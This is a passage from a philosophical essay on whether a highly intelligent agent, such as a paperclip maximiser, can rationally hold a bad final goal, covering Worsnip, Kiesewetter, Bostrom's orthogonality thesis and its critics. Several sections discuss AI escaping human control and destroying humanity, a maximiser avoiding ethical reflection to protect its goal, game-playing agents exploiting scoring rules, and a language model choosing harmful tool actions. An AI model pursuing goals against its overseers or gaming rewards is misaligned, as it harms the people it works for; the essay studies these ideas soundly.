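Kiesewetter doesn't require know-how. Like Fogal and Worsnip, he ties rationality to evidence-relative reasons, but he doesn't think that everyone who fails to respond to those reasons is *irrational*. He explains incoherence as a combination of attitudes that guarantees some failure to respond to reasons, and he extends this idea to single attitudes. On his view, an attitude is irrational by itself if no evidence could give the agent sufficient reason for it. He thinks indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational in this way.

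On Kiesewetter's account, it is not irrational to believe that the earth is flat, even with our evidence, because people could have had good evidence that it was. Kiesewetter can still say that a flat-earther is less than fully rational, so the dispute is partly about the word "irrational". But the word is most useful for beliefs like this one, and an account on which it doesn't apply here is hard to accept.

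Worsnip adds that the test measures how *reliably* an attitude goes against one's reasons, not how badly. Suppose we must always do what is best for everyone, counting each person equally. Intending to start a nuclear war would normally be a very serious failure to respond to one's reasons. But in some possible situation a nuclear war would do more good than harm, so the intention passes the test. Choosing a slightly smaller benefit for a relative over a slightly larger one for a stranger would be a minor failure, but it would be a failure in every possible situation, so Kiesewetter would have to call it irrational.

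Worsnip's 2018 review of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* suggests avoiding this problem by counting an individual attitude as irrational when it falls far enough short of what one's reasons support. The review notes that Kiesewetter would not welcome this repair. Kiesewetter wants a single account of irrationality, and the repair would need one account for bad combinations of attitudes and another for individual bad attitudes.

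### Do moral reasons count?

Worsnip holds that substantive rationality requires us to respond to all our evidence-relative reasons, including moral ones. Most people accept that someone can be irrational for ignoring evidence or neglecting their own health, and he sees no good ground for treating moral reasons differently.

He calls this position moderate. He uses "gross immorality" to mean acting against moral reasons that outweigh everything in favour of the action, and he holds that it is substantively irrational but need not be structurally irrational. So he agrees with Foot that a villain may be consistent, and with her opponents that a villain is making a mistake about reasons.

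Worsnip makes an exception for non-culpable ignorance, so the diner who couldn't have known about the salmonella was not irrational to eat the fish. He thinks the same is plausibly true of someone who knows the relevant facts but has misleading evidence about what morality requires, though some philosophers deny that anyone could be in this position. The exception would also excuse the chess beginner, who has had no chance to learn what the positions of the pieces imply, but not the flat-earther.

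Ignorance is no excuse when it is culpable, that is, when it comes from irrational beliefs or from "brute insensitivity to what is morally salient". If all moral ignorance were an excuse, people would be irrational only when they failed to live up to their own moral standards, and Worsnip's view would differ little from the view that only coherence matters.

### Five verdicts on the maximiser

The table below assumes that the maximiser is coherent and knows that its plans will kill people. Every row except the Humean one also assumes that there are decisive moral reasons against those plans.

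| View | What rationality depends on | Is the maximiser irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| Humean | Reasons that come from its own motives | No |
| Broome | Coherence alone | No, though it ought to stop |
| Lord | Reasons it can know and has the know-how to use | No, if people's deaths don't dispose it to stop |
| Kiesewetter | Evidence-relative reasons, but an attitude is irrational by itself only if no possible evidence could support it | Arguably yes if paperclips are its final end, no if they are only a means |
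| Worsnip | All evidence-relative reasons, including moral ones | Yes, unless its moral ignorance is non-culpable |

Kiesewetter's verdict depends on the kind of end. Suppose that a tyrant will destroy the earth unless someone makes as many paperclips as possible. Anyone with good evidence of this has a strong reason to intend to make them. Evidence could therefore support the intention to maximise paperclips as a means, so by Kiesewetter's test that intention is not irrational, even for an agent that has never heard of such a tyrant.

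The tyrant's threat is evidence only that paperclips are useful, so it does not support maximising them for their own sake. If the tyrant instead demanded that someone *value* paperclips for their own sake, the threat would be a reason of the wrong kind, like a bribe to believe that it is raining, and Kiesewetter sets such reasons aside. On his account, the maximiser's final end is irrational if no other evidence could show that paperclips are worth pursuing for their own sake no matter what is sacrificed.

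Worsnip thinks this sensitivity to description is a weakness. We can describe the same intention as an intention to torture a baby or as an intention to torture a baby for fun. Perhaps some evidence could support the first, if torture were the only way to save the universe, but none could support the second. Without a rule for choosing between descriptions, Kiesewetter could reach whichever verdict he liked. The objection is weaker for the maximiser's end, because whether it wants paperclips for their own sake doesn't depend on our choice of words. But if we describe its plan only as a plan to melt down a city, some possible evidence could support it. So the maximiser could have an irrational end without any irrational plans.

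Even the verdict on the maximiser's end is uncertain if evidence can mislead an agent about what matters. A maximiser's teachers might have been right about everything it could check, and might tell it that only paperclips matter. If their testimony is good evidence, it supports the maximiser's final end, and Kiesewetter could not call that end irrational in every maximiser.

On Worsnip's view, misleading testimony would excuse only the maximiser that received it. Another maximiser might have received none, have read everything people have written about pain, and predict exactly how much pain its plans will cause, yet be unmoved. Its ignorance is culpable because it comes from insensitivity rather than misleading evidence, so this maximiser is substantively irrational.

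Suppose that this maximiser is unmoved because its designers left it unable to recognise suffering as a reason. It seems odd to call its ignorance culpable when it could not have done better. Worsnip could reply that his test concerns the source of the ignorance, not whether the agent is to blame, and that a flat-earther would be just as irrational if his upbringing had left him unable to trust scientists. But the flat-earther presumably learns from testimony on other subjects, so he already treats the relevant kind of evidence as evidence. The maximiser may never have treated anyone's suffering as a reason for anything, except when it affected the supply of paperclips. Worsnip's verdict on the maximiser therefore depends on whether knowing what pain is like, or how people respond to it, is already evidence that there is a reason to prevent it.

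## Does skill in forming beliefs extend to choosing ends?

The maximiser may never have treated suffering as a reason for anything, but it constantly treats evidence as a reason for belief. It could not run a steel industry without weighing measurements, reports and rival theories. Some philosophers think that a single capacity, reason, guides us both in what to believe and in what to pursue. If they are right, it is puzzling that the maximiser is so bad at choosing ends when it is so good at forming beliefs.

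### One capacity or two?

Kant held that theoretical reason, which concerns what is the case, and practical reason, which concerns what to do, are ultimately "one and the same reason" applied in different ways. He wanted to find a principle common to both uses, but kept putting this off in his best-known works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason*, Onora O'Neill argues that the common principle is the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. On this view, the imperative governs thinking because it governs all our activities, and thinking is one of them.

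Vaccarino Bremner, in *The Unity of Reason, Reconsidered*, doubts that this was Kant's answer, because Kant already had the categorical imperative when he wrote that he still hoped to find the common principle. But even if O'Neill is right, the maximiser's methods for assessing evidence could pass Kant's test, since everyone could adopt them, even though its policy of turning people into paperclips would fail. The maximiser could also use those methods because they work, without asking whether everyone could follow its principles.

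Thomas Nagel compared desires with beliefs. Beliefs supply the material for theoretical reasoning, but the principles by which we draw conclusions from them are not just more beliefs. He thought desires may likewise supply material for practical reasoning, but that something other than desire explains how reasons work. On this view, we could use reason to criticise our desires as well as to satisfy them.

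In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) says that reasons for believing, caring and acting are all facts that count in favour of something. Fingerprints on a gun can count in favour of a belief, and the fact that an ambulance might save someone's life counts in favour of calling one. Parfit thinks the most important practical reasons are reasons for having our aims. If an aim is worth achieving, the facts that make it so give us a reason to have it and to pursue it.

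But Parfit did not think that failing to respond to one kind of reason means failing to respond to the other. Chappell's *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* (2009) quotes Parfit's example of someone who smokes because he irrationally believes it is good for his health. Parfit says the smoker's only mistake is in the belief, so it would be misleading to call his act irrational. If someone can act well on a bad belief, perhaps the maximiser can have excellent beliefs and go wrong only in its aims. Parfit treats the two kinds of reason as alike, but his view doesn't imply that anyone who is good at responding to one is good at responding to the other.

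### The coherent counter-inductivist

A better argument for a single capacity begins with the fact that coherence is not enough for good belief. Suppose a machine shows a red or a green light each time we press a button. We know nothing else about it, and it has shown red ten times in a row. Michael Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, distinguishes three views about such cases. An inductivist thinks the run makes another red more likely, a sceptic thinks it makes no difference, and a counter-inductivist thinks it makes another red less likely.

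Let *r* be the number of reds so far and *g* the number of greens. An inductivist can use a rule associated with Laplace, which sets the probability that the next light will be red at (r + 1)/(r + g + 2). A counter-inductivist can set it at (g + 1)/(r + g + 2) instead. Both start at ½. The table shows the probability each of them gives, before the first press, to each possible result of the first two presses.

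| First two lights | Inductivist | Counter-inductivist |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Red, green | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Green, red | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Green, green | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |

Each column adds up to 1. The same is true for any number of presses, because each agent's probabilities for red and green always add up to 1. Both agents also update in the standard Bayesian way. When the first light is red, for example, the counter-inductivist divides her probability for two reds by her probability for a first red, and gets 1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3.

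After ten reds, the inductivist's probability for another red is 11/12 and the counter-inductivist's is 1/12. Both have seen the same evidence and have coherent probabilities, but they expect opposite things.

The counter-inductivist's pattern of reasoning is sometimes right. Huemer compares it with Russian roulette, in which each pull that doesn't fire makes the next one more dangerous, as long as nobody re-spins the cylinder. But we have no evidence that the machine works like a revolver. Her mistake is about what her evidence supports, so it is substantive.

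Some Bayesians would deny that the counter-inductivist has made a mistake, because they think any coherent starting probabilities are rational. Worsnip finds it incredible that, on this view, someone who began with a high enough probability that pink elephants would invade China if it rained tomorrow could rationally expect the invasion on seeing rain. But even if these Bayesians are right, the counter-inductivist will predict badly unless the lights happen to reverse themselves, so a good predictor must have something besides coherence.

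Another content-neutral rule, treating possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them, doesn't supply what is missing. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. There are 11 possible proportions of red in ten presses, from none to all, but 1,024 possible sequences of lights. If we treat the proportions as equally likely, ten reds have a probability of 1/11, and we get Laplace's rule. If we treat the sequences as equally likely, ten reds have a probability of 1/1,024, and we become sceptics.

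Huemer's partial solution is to consider which facts would explain the others. This is sensible, but it requires judging which facts explain which. Broome found a similar problem for preferences, since we cannot apply transitivity until we decide which differences between outcomes matter.

We can now state the argument for a single capacity:

1. An agent with coherent beliefs may still be very bad at prediction.
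2. So an agent that predicts well must also respond correctly to evidence, which is a kind of reason.
3. Reasons for ends are also considerations that count in favour of an attitude.
4. An agent that is very good at responding to reasons for belief should therefore be able to respond to reasons for ends, unless something prevents it.

The argument applies to intelligent agents even if we define intelligence without mentioning good ends. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites one such definition, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and notes that there are others. A counter-inductivist would achieve little in most environments.

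Expected utility makes the challenge to Humeans more precise because it combines probabilities with utilities. A Humean may say that the probabilities should fit the evidence but that the utilities only measure what the agent prefers. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues instead that rational choices maximise the expectation of a kind of objective goodness. On this view, the maximiser goes wrong about goodness much as the counter-inductivist goes wrong about probability. The Humean has to explain why reasons constrain probabilities but not utilities.

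One weak point is the inference from predicting well to having a general capacity to respond to reasons. A simple program could apply Laplace's rule to the lights without any concept of a reason. The maximiser is more sophisticated, because it must also choose between methods of inference and decide which evidence to trust, but its skill may still be specific to questions about how the world works.

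### Correction by outcomes

Perhaps skill in forming beliefs doesn't extend to choosing ends because only predictions can turn out false. If we expect a green light and see a red one, we know that we were wrong. When the maximiser makes paperclips, nothing that happens in its factory shows that it should have wanted something else. Evolution tends to eliminate animals that expect the future to reverse the past, and engineers discard programs that predict badly. These pressures could make an agent good at prediction without making it good at choosing ends.

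This reply needs qualifying, because no one can learn from outcomes alone. The counter-inductivist has been wrong about the last nine lights, but she is now more confident than ever that the next one will be green. If we object that her method keeps failing, she can answer that, by her method, repeated failure is a sign that it will succeed next time. She can learn from her mistakes only if she already treats past failures as evidence of future ones.

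An agent also can't test some beliefs against outcomes. Suppose a woman believes that she is a brain in a vat and that scientists are feeding her a perfect simulation of ordinary life. She expects the same experiences as we do, so no experience will prove her wrong, but we would still think her belief unreasonable. The maximiser has to form beliefs about such possibilities too, because a simulated factory makes no real paperclips.

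An intelligent agent must therefore form some beliefs well without any correction. But it may do this with habits that worked where correction was available. If it learned from problems in steelmaking to prefer simple explanations, the same habit might lead it to reject the story about the vat. People's ends also get something like correction, as when a man becomes rich and finds that it bores him. But he is disappointed because he also cares about not being bored. The maximiser cares about nothing except paperclips, so it could go on for ever without a disappointment that counted against its end. The reply gives a believable account of why the maximiser's skill in forming beliefs might stop at ends, though it does not prove that it must.

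### Are norms of belief only means?

Another reply is that we ought to follow the evidence only because true beliefs help us get what we want. If so, the maximiser weighs evidence well because it is good at choosing means, and it has no independent grasp of reasons that could extend to its ends.

Hannon and Woodard's *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity* sets out the main objection to this view, Thomas Kelly's point that what we have reason to believe does not seem to depend on our goals. Alexei, for example, has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that if he accepted this he would treat her coldly and the marriage would end, so he convinces himself that she is faithful. The belief serves the goal he cares about most but goes against his evidence. In another example, Max wants to avoid learning how a television series ends. When a colleague shouts that Max's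 favourite character died, Max has a reason to believe it, even though believing it frustrates his goal.

One answer is that everyone has goals, and true beliefs generally help people achieve them. Hannon and Woodard reply that many truths are of no use to a particular person. Someone who decides without evidence that Central Park contains exactly 1,765,920 blades of grass has formed a bad belief even if nothing he wants depends on the number. It doesn't help to say that following the evidence is a useful general policy. Even a generally reliable map gives us no reason to follow it when we have good grounds for thinking it will lead us astray.

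Hannon and Woodard agree that norms of belief are useful, but say the norms serve *collective* goals. If everyone follows the same norms, we can rely on what others tell us. Alexei is therefore open to criticism even though breaking the norms benefits him.

This makes better sense of Alexei's case, but it makes it harder to treat belief as special. A community needs its members not to kill each other at least as much as it needs them to be reliable witnesses. If collective goals can support norms of belief that apply to people regardless of what they want, they could support norms about ends too. Such norms would give *us* grounds for criticising the maximiser, but it would not follow that the maximiser could discover anything wrong with its end by being good at science.

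If Kelly is right, some reasons do not depend on what an agent wants, so a Humean cannot reject reasons for ends merely because they would not depend on it either. But a paperclip maximiser could still weigh evidence carefully only when the answer affected the supply of paperclips, and believe whatever it liked about the grass in Central Park. It would then lack part of theoretical reason, but not a part it needed to make paperclips.

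### Are there any facts about ends?

A more fundamental reply is that skill in forming beliefs works by tracking facts, and there may be no facts about which ends are worth having. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain one source of this doubt. If you believe that you went shopping on Wednesday and find out that you didn't, you should give up the belief. But if you intend to go shopping on Wednesday, finding out that you haven't gone yet is no reason to give up the intention. A belief ought to match the facts, as a sketch of a finished building ought to match the building, but an intention guides what you do, much as an architect's blueprint guides construction.

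Intentions do not describe the world, but they may still be responses to it. My intention to call an ambulance does not describe anyone's injuries, but the injuries are my reason for it. The question is whether there are facts about what counts in favour of what. Expressivists say that when we call something a reason for acting, we express a desire or plan rather than state a fact.

Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that belief has norms too. The claim that ten reds support expecting another is a claim about what we ought to believe. A philosopher who thinks that science leaves no room for facts about reasons should therefore be equally suspicious of reasons for belief. She should also be suspicious of the means-end requirement, which Humeans usually accept.

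The two cases still differ. Even if there were no facts about what we ought to expect, there would be a fact about which light comes next, and we could count how often each agent predicted it correctly. We can assess ends this way only if some things really are worth pursuing. According to *The (Very) Last Word*, a First Things review of Nagel's book *The Last Word*, Nagel readily grants that practical reasoning is more plausibly treated as subjective than theoretical reasoning is. The argument for a single capacity therefore cannot establish realism about ends. It shows only that if there are facts about what is worth pursuing, it would be surprising if an excellent reasoner who looked for them could never find any.

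### From a belief about reasons to a new end

Suppose that there are such facts. The maximiser would still have to get from knowing them to wanting something different. The most direct route is as follows:

1. It acquires the concept of a normative reason.
2. It comes to believe that people's suffering is a decisive reason against its plans, and so that it ought to stop.
3. It satisfies the enkratic requirement by forming the intention to stop.
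4. It cannot coherently intend both to stop and to maximise paperclips, so it gives up its end.

The maximiser could acquire the concept of a reason without forming any beliefs about what it has reason to do. It needs to predict what people will do, and we often do things because we think we ought to. So it has to learn what we call right and wrong, much as an anthropologist learns which foods a community forbids. But an anthropologist can describe the rules perfectly without thinking that anyone has a reason to follow them. The maximiser can predict that we will resist being turned into paperclips if it knows that we think this is wrong, and knowing whether we are right would not improve the prediction.

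A very thoughtful maximiser might ask whether we are right. If realists are correct and it reasons well enough, it may conclude that we are. But it would have to consider the question worth answering, and its work gives it little reason to do so.

The maximiser might also form the belief and remain unmoved, as people often do. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that he should go back to work on a conference paper. They also describe a narrow view of practical reasoning, on which it ends once we have worked out what we ought to do, and forming the intention is a further step. On this view, the maximiser could reason perfectly and still not change its plans.

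Humeans think that a new belief can change what an agent wants only by connecting with something it already wants. In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith gives the example of someone who wants to buy a Picasso and doesn't know that the painting in front of him is one. We may say that he should buy the painting, but only because he has missed a fact that bears on a desire he already has. The maximiser has no desire to do what it ought to do, so on this view a belief about what it ought to do would not change what it wants.

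Nagel and other opponents of Humeans reply that beliefs about reasons can motivate us without an earlier desire. When the belief that a friend needs help moves someone to act, we can say that she wants to help, but this may only mean that the belief moved her. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, many of these opponents hold that even theoretical reasoning requires a basic disposition to respond to reasons, since without it reflecting on good evidence would never change our beliefs, and they ask why the same disposition could not change our intentions.

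This is the best support at this step of the argument for a single capacity that governs both beliefs and ends. However, it shows only that an agent could have a disposition to adjust both to its reasons. An agent might also adjust its beliefs to its reasons but have no disposition to adjust its ends. If it believed that it ought to stop pursuing an end but carried on, it would be akratic, and we could then call it incoherent.

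The maximiser could avoid even this charge by revising the belief instead, as the wide-scope reading of the enkratic requirement allows. Way's rules about basing forbid it to drop a well-founded belief merely because it is going to carry on as before, but they would not prevent it from avoiding the belief in the first place. If the maximiser expects that thinking about ethics will lead it to make fewer paperclips, its present end gives it a reason not to think about ethics. Avoiding the question would not be incoherent and, unlike Alexei, the maximiser would not have to believe anything against its evidence.

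### Judgements and choices in language models

Language models have learned from much human writing about right and wrong, so they are an obvious place to look for a gap between moral judgement and choice. Jaipersaud and Creager found some evidence of one in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model's judgements about the severity of harms and the importance of goals explained only a little over half of the variation in its choices between them. In short fictional scenarios, it also chose harm more often when it had to select a software tool than when it described its next step.

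This resembles weakness of will, but it could have other explanations. The model could have judged one harm more severe than another without judging that it ought not to cause the more severe one, because it may have thought some goals were important enough to justify the harm. It may also have answered the questions about severity by predicting what people would say, without accepting those judgements itself. Finally, being asked to use a tool may have changed its judgement about the situation, in which case its choice could have matched its judgement each time.

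A more direct test would ask a model whether it *ought* to take a particular action and then have it choose in the same scenario and format. If it often did what it had just called wrong, we could not explain this by saying that a change of format had changed its judgement. But we would still not know whether the model believed what it had said. Perfect agreement between its judgements and choices would not show that the judgements guided the choices, since training could have produced both separately. Researchers could investigate this by changing the model's judgement with a good argument that doesn't mention the choice, then checking whether its choice changes too.

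## Can a highly intelligent agent have an irrational final goal?

Suppose Worsnip is right that a maximiser unmoved by the pain it causes is substantively irrational. It could still be extremely intelligent if intelligence doesn't include responding correctly to reasons for ends. Bostrom's definition doesn't include this, since by "intelligence" he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any amount of this skill could in principle have more or less any final goal.

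Intelligence of this kind involves some substantive rationality. The counter-inductivist had coherent probabilities and still predicted badly, so a good predictor must also respond correctly to evidence. But Bostrom's definition does not address whether a goal is worth having.

Bostrom therefore doesn't have to defend the maximiser's rationality. He takes no stand on whether Parfit is right that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Even if it is, a man with this indifference could be excellent at planning, including at getting all his operations moved to Tuesdays. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and that motivate everyone who understands them. But an agent could be highly intelligent and still lack the faculty it needs to understand them.

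The thesis is easiest to accept if Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom thinks it could still be true if Hume was wrong. A very intelligent agent might never form the beliefs that motivate by themselves, or it might have desires strong enough to override them. It might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Claiming that a highly intelligent maximiser is possible is different from claiming that it is likely or that it is rational. Bostrom's thesis is only about possibility, and he notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of arguing that hostile AI is possible and then treating it as likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on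 a more modest version of the thesis, that making a system very intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This version doesn't show that a maximiser is likely, but it means that designers can't rely on intelligence to prevent one.

### Armstrong's argument for possibility

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted form of the thesis. He excludes goals too complex for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He also excludes goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

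Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to get as much as it can of whatever reward we specify. We could reward it for paperclips or for curing malaria without changing anything else about it. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment in which an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources, wants paperclips and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue them as effectively as possible. The designer itself could not exist, but if it would succeed, such a machine is possible.

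A critic could answer that we don't know that the designer would succeed. Armstrong tries to show how much the critic then has to believe. If no efficient real-world agent could have a certain goal, the following must also be true:

1. A human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build such an agent would fail.
2. A rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself could not pursue it efficiently.
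3. No evolutionary pressure and no pattern of rewards in training could produce an efficient agent with that goal.

Armstrong thinks the second of these contradicts everything we know about human nature. A rich country that had to maximise paperclips to avoid destruction would presumably become very good at it.

His most persuasive argument separates knowing from wanting. Suppose we could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. We could connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. The AI would ask which of its options led to the most paperclips and then take that option, so together they would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. The oracle might know that paperclips are not worth maximising, but the AI would never ask. An oracle with good ends of its own might refuse to help, but this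 would rule out the maximiser only if every possible oracle had good ends.

Some critics of the thesis claim that every superintelligence people could design would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong points out that this would have to happen despite designers with a different goal doing everything they could to prevent it. He finds it more plausible that people couldn't design a superintelligence with certain kinds of goal. He admits that he hasn't proved the thesis for the AIs that people could actually build.

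### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way others use the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity roughly as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. An agent of any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI might destroy humanity.

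Müller and Cannon (2021) discuss the standard argument that AI is an existential risk. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise concerns *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them as a result. A general intelligence greater than ours should be able to do this too, so we can't assume that it could have any goal.

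Müller and Cannon doubt that the argument works with instrumental intelligence alone. A chess program can beat every human player without any information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. In their view, an AI that could think like the general could also ask whether winning was worthwhile. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The standard argument implies that it could work out that dominating the world would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they think this limit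 is arbitrary.

But the general gives up the battle to win the war, and she can make that choice without asking whether the war is worth winning. The Go program could likewise consider things beyond the board in order to win. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, also argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

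Müller and Cannon list four ways to explain why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and find them all implausible. Häggström considers each in turn:

1. *It cannot reflect on its goals.* Häggström agrees that this is wrong. A superintelligence by definition surpasses people in virtually every domain, and ethical reasoning is one of them.
2. *It can reflect on its goals but would not do so.* It would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals. Häggström thinks it would sometimes reflect on its final goals too, but how often is an open question and may depend on its design.
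3. *It would reflect on its goals but never revise them.* Häggström thinks this is nearly right, because a maximiser would judge any new goal by its old one. The exceptions are threats and bargains of the kind that he, Miller and Yampolskiy described.
4. *It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.* Häggström rules this out because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve.

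Bostrom allows that the agent may lack the faculty for understanding moral facts. Häggström's first answer gives up this possibility, but he can do without it because his defence rests mainly on his third answer.

He also explains why the line between the Go program's thoughts need not be arbitrary. An agent may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe it. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If "negative utility" means that the program would win fewer games, the claim may be false, in which case the program will reject it. If it means that there would be less happiness in the world, the program can accept the claim without caring about it.

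A moral realist would say that killing everyone is bad regardless of anyone's goals. Häggström accepts that most of his reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who learns them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but thinks we should give it some probability.

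Häggström also admits to some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that an agent that switched for this reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. His answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind, which the realist denies.

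Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goal as a point moving through the space of possible goals. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but would always settle on the one goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. An intermediate possibility is that it could settle in a limited number of places, some good and some bad, in which case designers would have to start the AI's goal near a good one.

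### Knowing what is right and not caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung thinks that Müller and Cannon's objection does not count against the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is only that a superintelligence might not *want* to do what it morally ought to do, even if it is better than anyone at working that out and at writing ethics papers. If it wants only paperclips, its skill at moral reasoning gives it no motive to stop making them.

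Moral internalism seems to close this gap. In its strongest form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it would apparently have to be motivated to act morally. Dung notes that neither internalism nor moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, is a fringe view. In a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

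Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what intelligent agents will do. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they would say that he doesn't sincerely judge that he ought to do anything. Perhaps he uses "ought" only to report what other people consider obligatory. Internalists could say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned us all into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

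This is a convincing answer to the argument from internalism. A realist could say that an agent incapable of sincere moral judgement has missed some important truths, and so isn't better than us in every domain. But it could still be better than us at prediction and planning, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires. Many internalists also hold weaker views, such as that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override the moral one. A maximiser might be neither normal nor rational in these senses, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than any moral motive.

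Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score. Engineers can use it to make a system excel by almost any scoring rule. Some programs that play video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game as its designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether every scoring rule could teach a system the wide range of skills a superintelligence would need.

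### From possible to likely

An intelligent maximiser might be possible and still be so improbable that we needn't expect one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, compares it to a brilliant reasoner who rejects the theory of evolution. We can imagine such a reasoner, but we would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, because it would be good at reasoning in general. The argument can be set out like this:

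1. Some ends, such as pleasure, are objectively worth pursuing, and maximising paperclips is not.
2. Instrumental rationality is only a part of general rationality. Expecting an AI to have that part alone is like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes.
3. An AI that could take over the world would know a great deal of mathematics, as well as truths such as that no bachelor is married. These are not facts about the physical world. If it can discover them, it can also discover which ends are worthless.
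4. If it is fully rational, it will then give up its worthless ends.

Bentham's Bulldog is about 85 per cent confident in moral realism and about 50 per cent confident in the orthogonality thesis. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that people and AI will agree about values. It adds that such an AI would follow the moral truth whether or not its designers wanted it to.

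The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of the argument. A maximiser needs calculus to run its factories, so it has a reason to learn it. Mathematical errors also tend to be discovered, because they lead to contradictions or to practical failures such as a collapsed bridge. Caligula's values, however, can be perfectly coherent, so working out their consequences may never reveal anything wrong with them.

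The argument also has a gap between its second and fourth steps. The comparison with black holes makes it plausible that a superintelligence would reach true *beliefs* on every subject, perhaps including ethics. The fourth step requires an agent that also adjusts its ends to those beliefs, which Bostrom doesn't count as part of intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a maximiser that experienced pleasure would see that pleasure was more worth pursuing than paperclips, just as people overcome some of their instincts on reflection. But people who overcome disgust or prejudice usually have other concerns, such as fairness, that support the change, and the maximiser has none.

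So the argument should make us less confident that a superintelligence would have bad ends. How much less depends on how probable we find moral realism and internalism, and we can't work that out from estimates of how intelligent the AI will be.

Dung describes another reason, suggested by Peter Railton, to expect intelligent agents to be moral. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Railton cites research on psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's sensitivity to ethics without also damaging its ability to solve problems. This is a better argument about likelihood because it concerns how agents learn, not whether a bad agent is conceivable. However, the evidence comes from humans, and an AI might learn differently. *Instrumental convergence and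 power-seeking* (2026) looks at AI systems themselves and endorses the argument that language models have a high degree of moral understanding, and so are much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people specify their goals.

### Do values come with knowledge?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more general reason to think that knowledge and values develop together. Animals evolved to perceive and learn about what mattered to their survival. A bitter taste is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis relies on a separation between knowledge and values that is convenient in mathematics but doesn't exist in living things.

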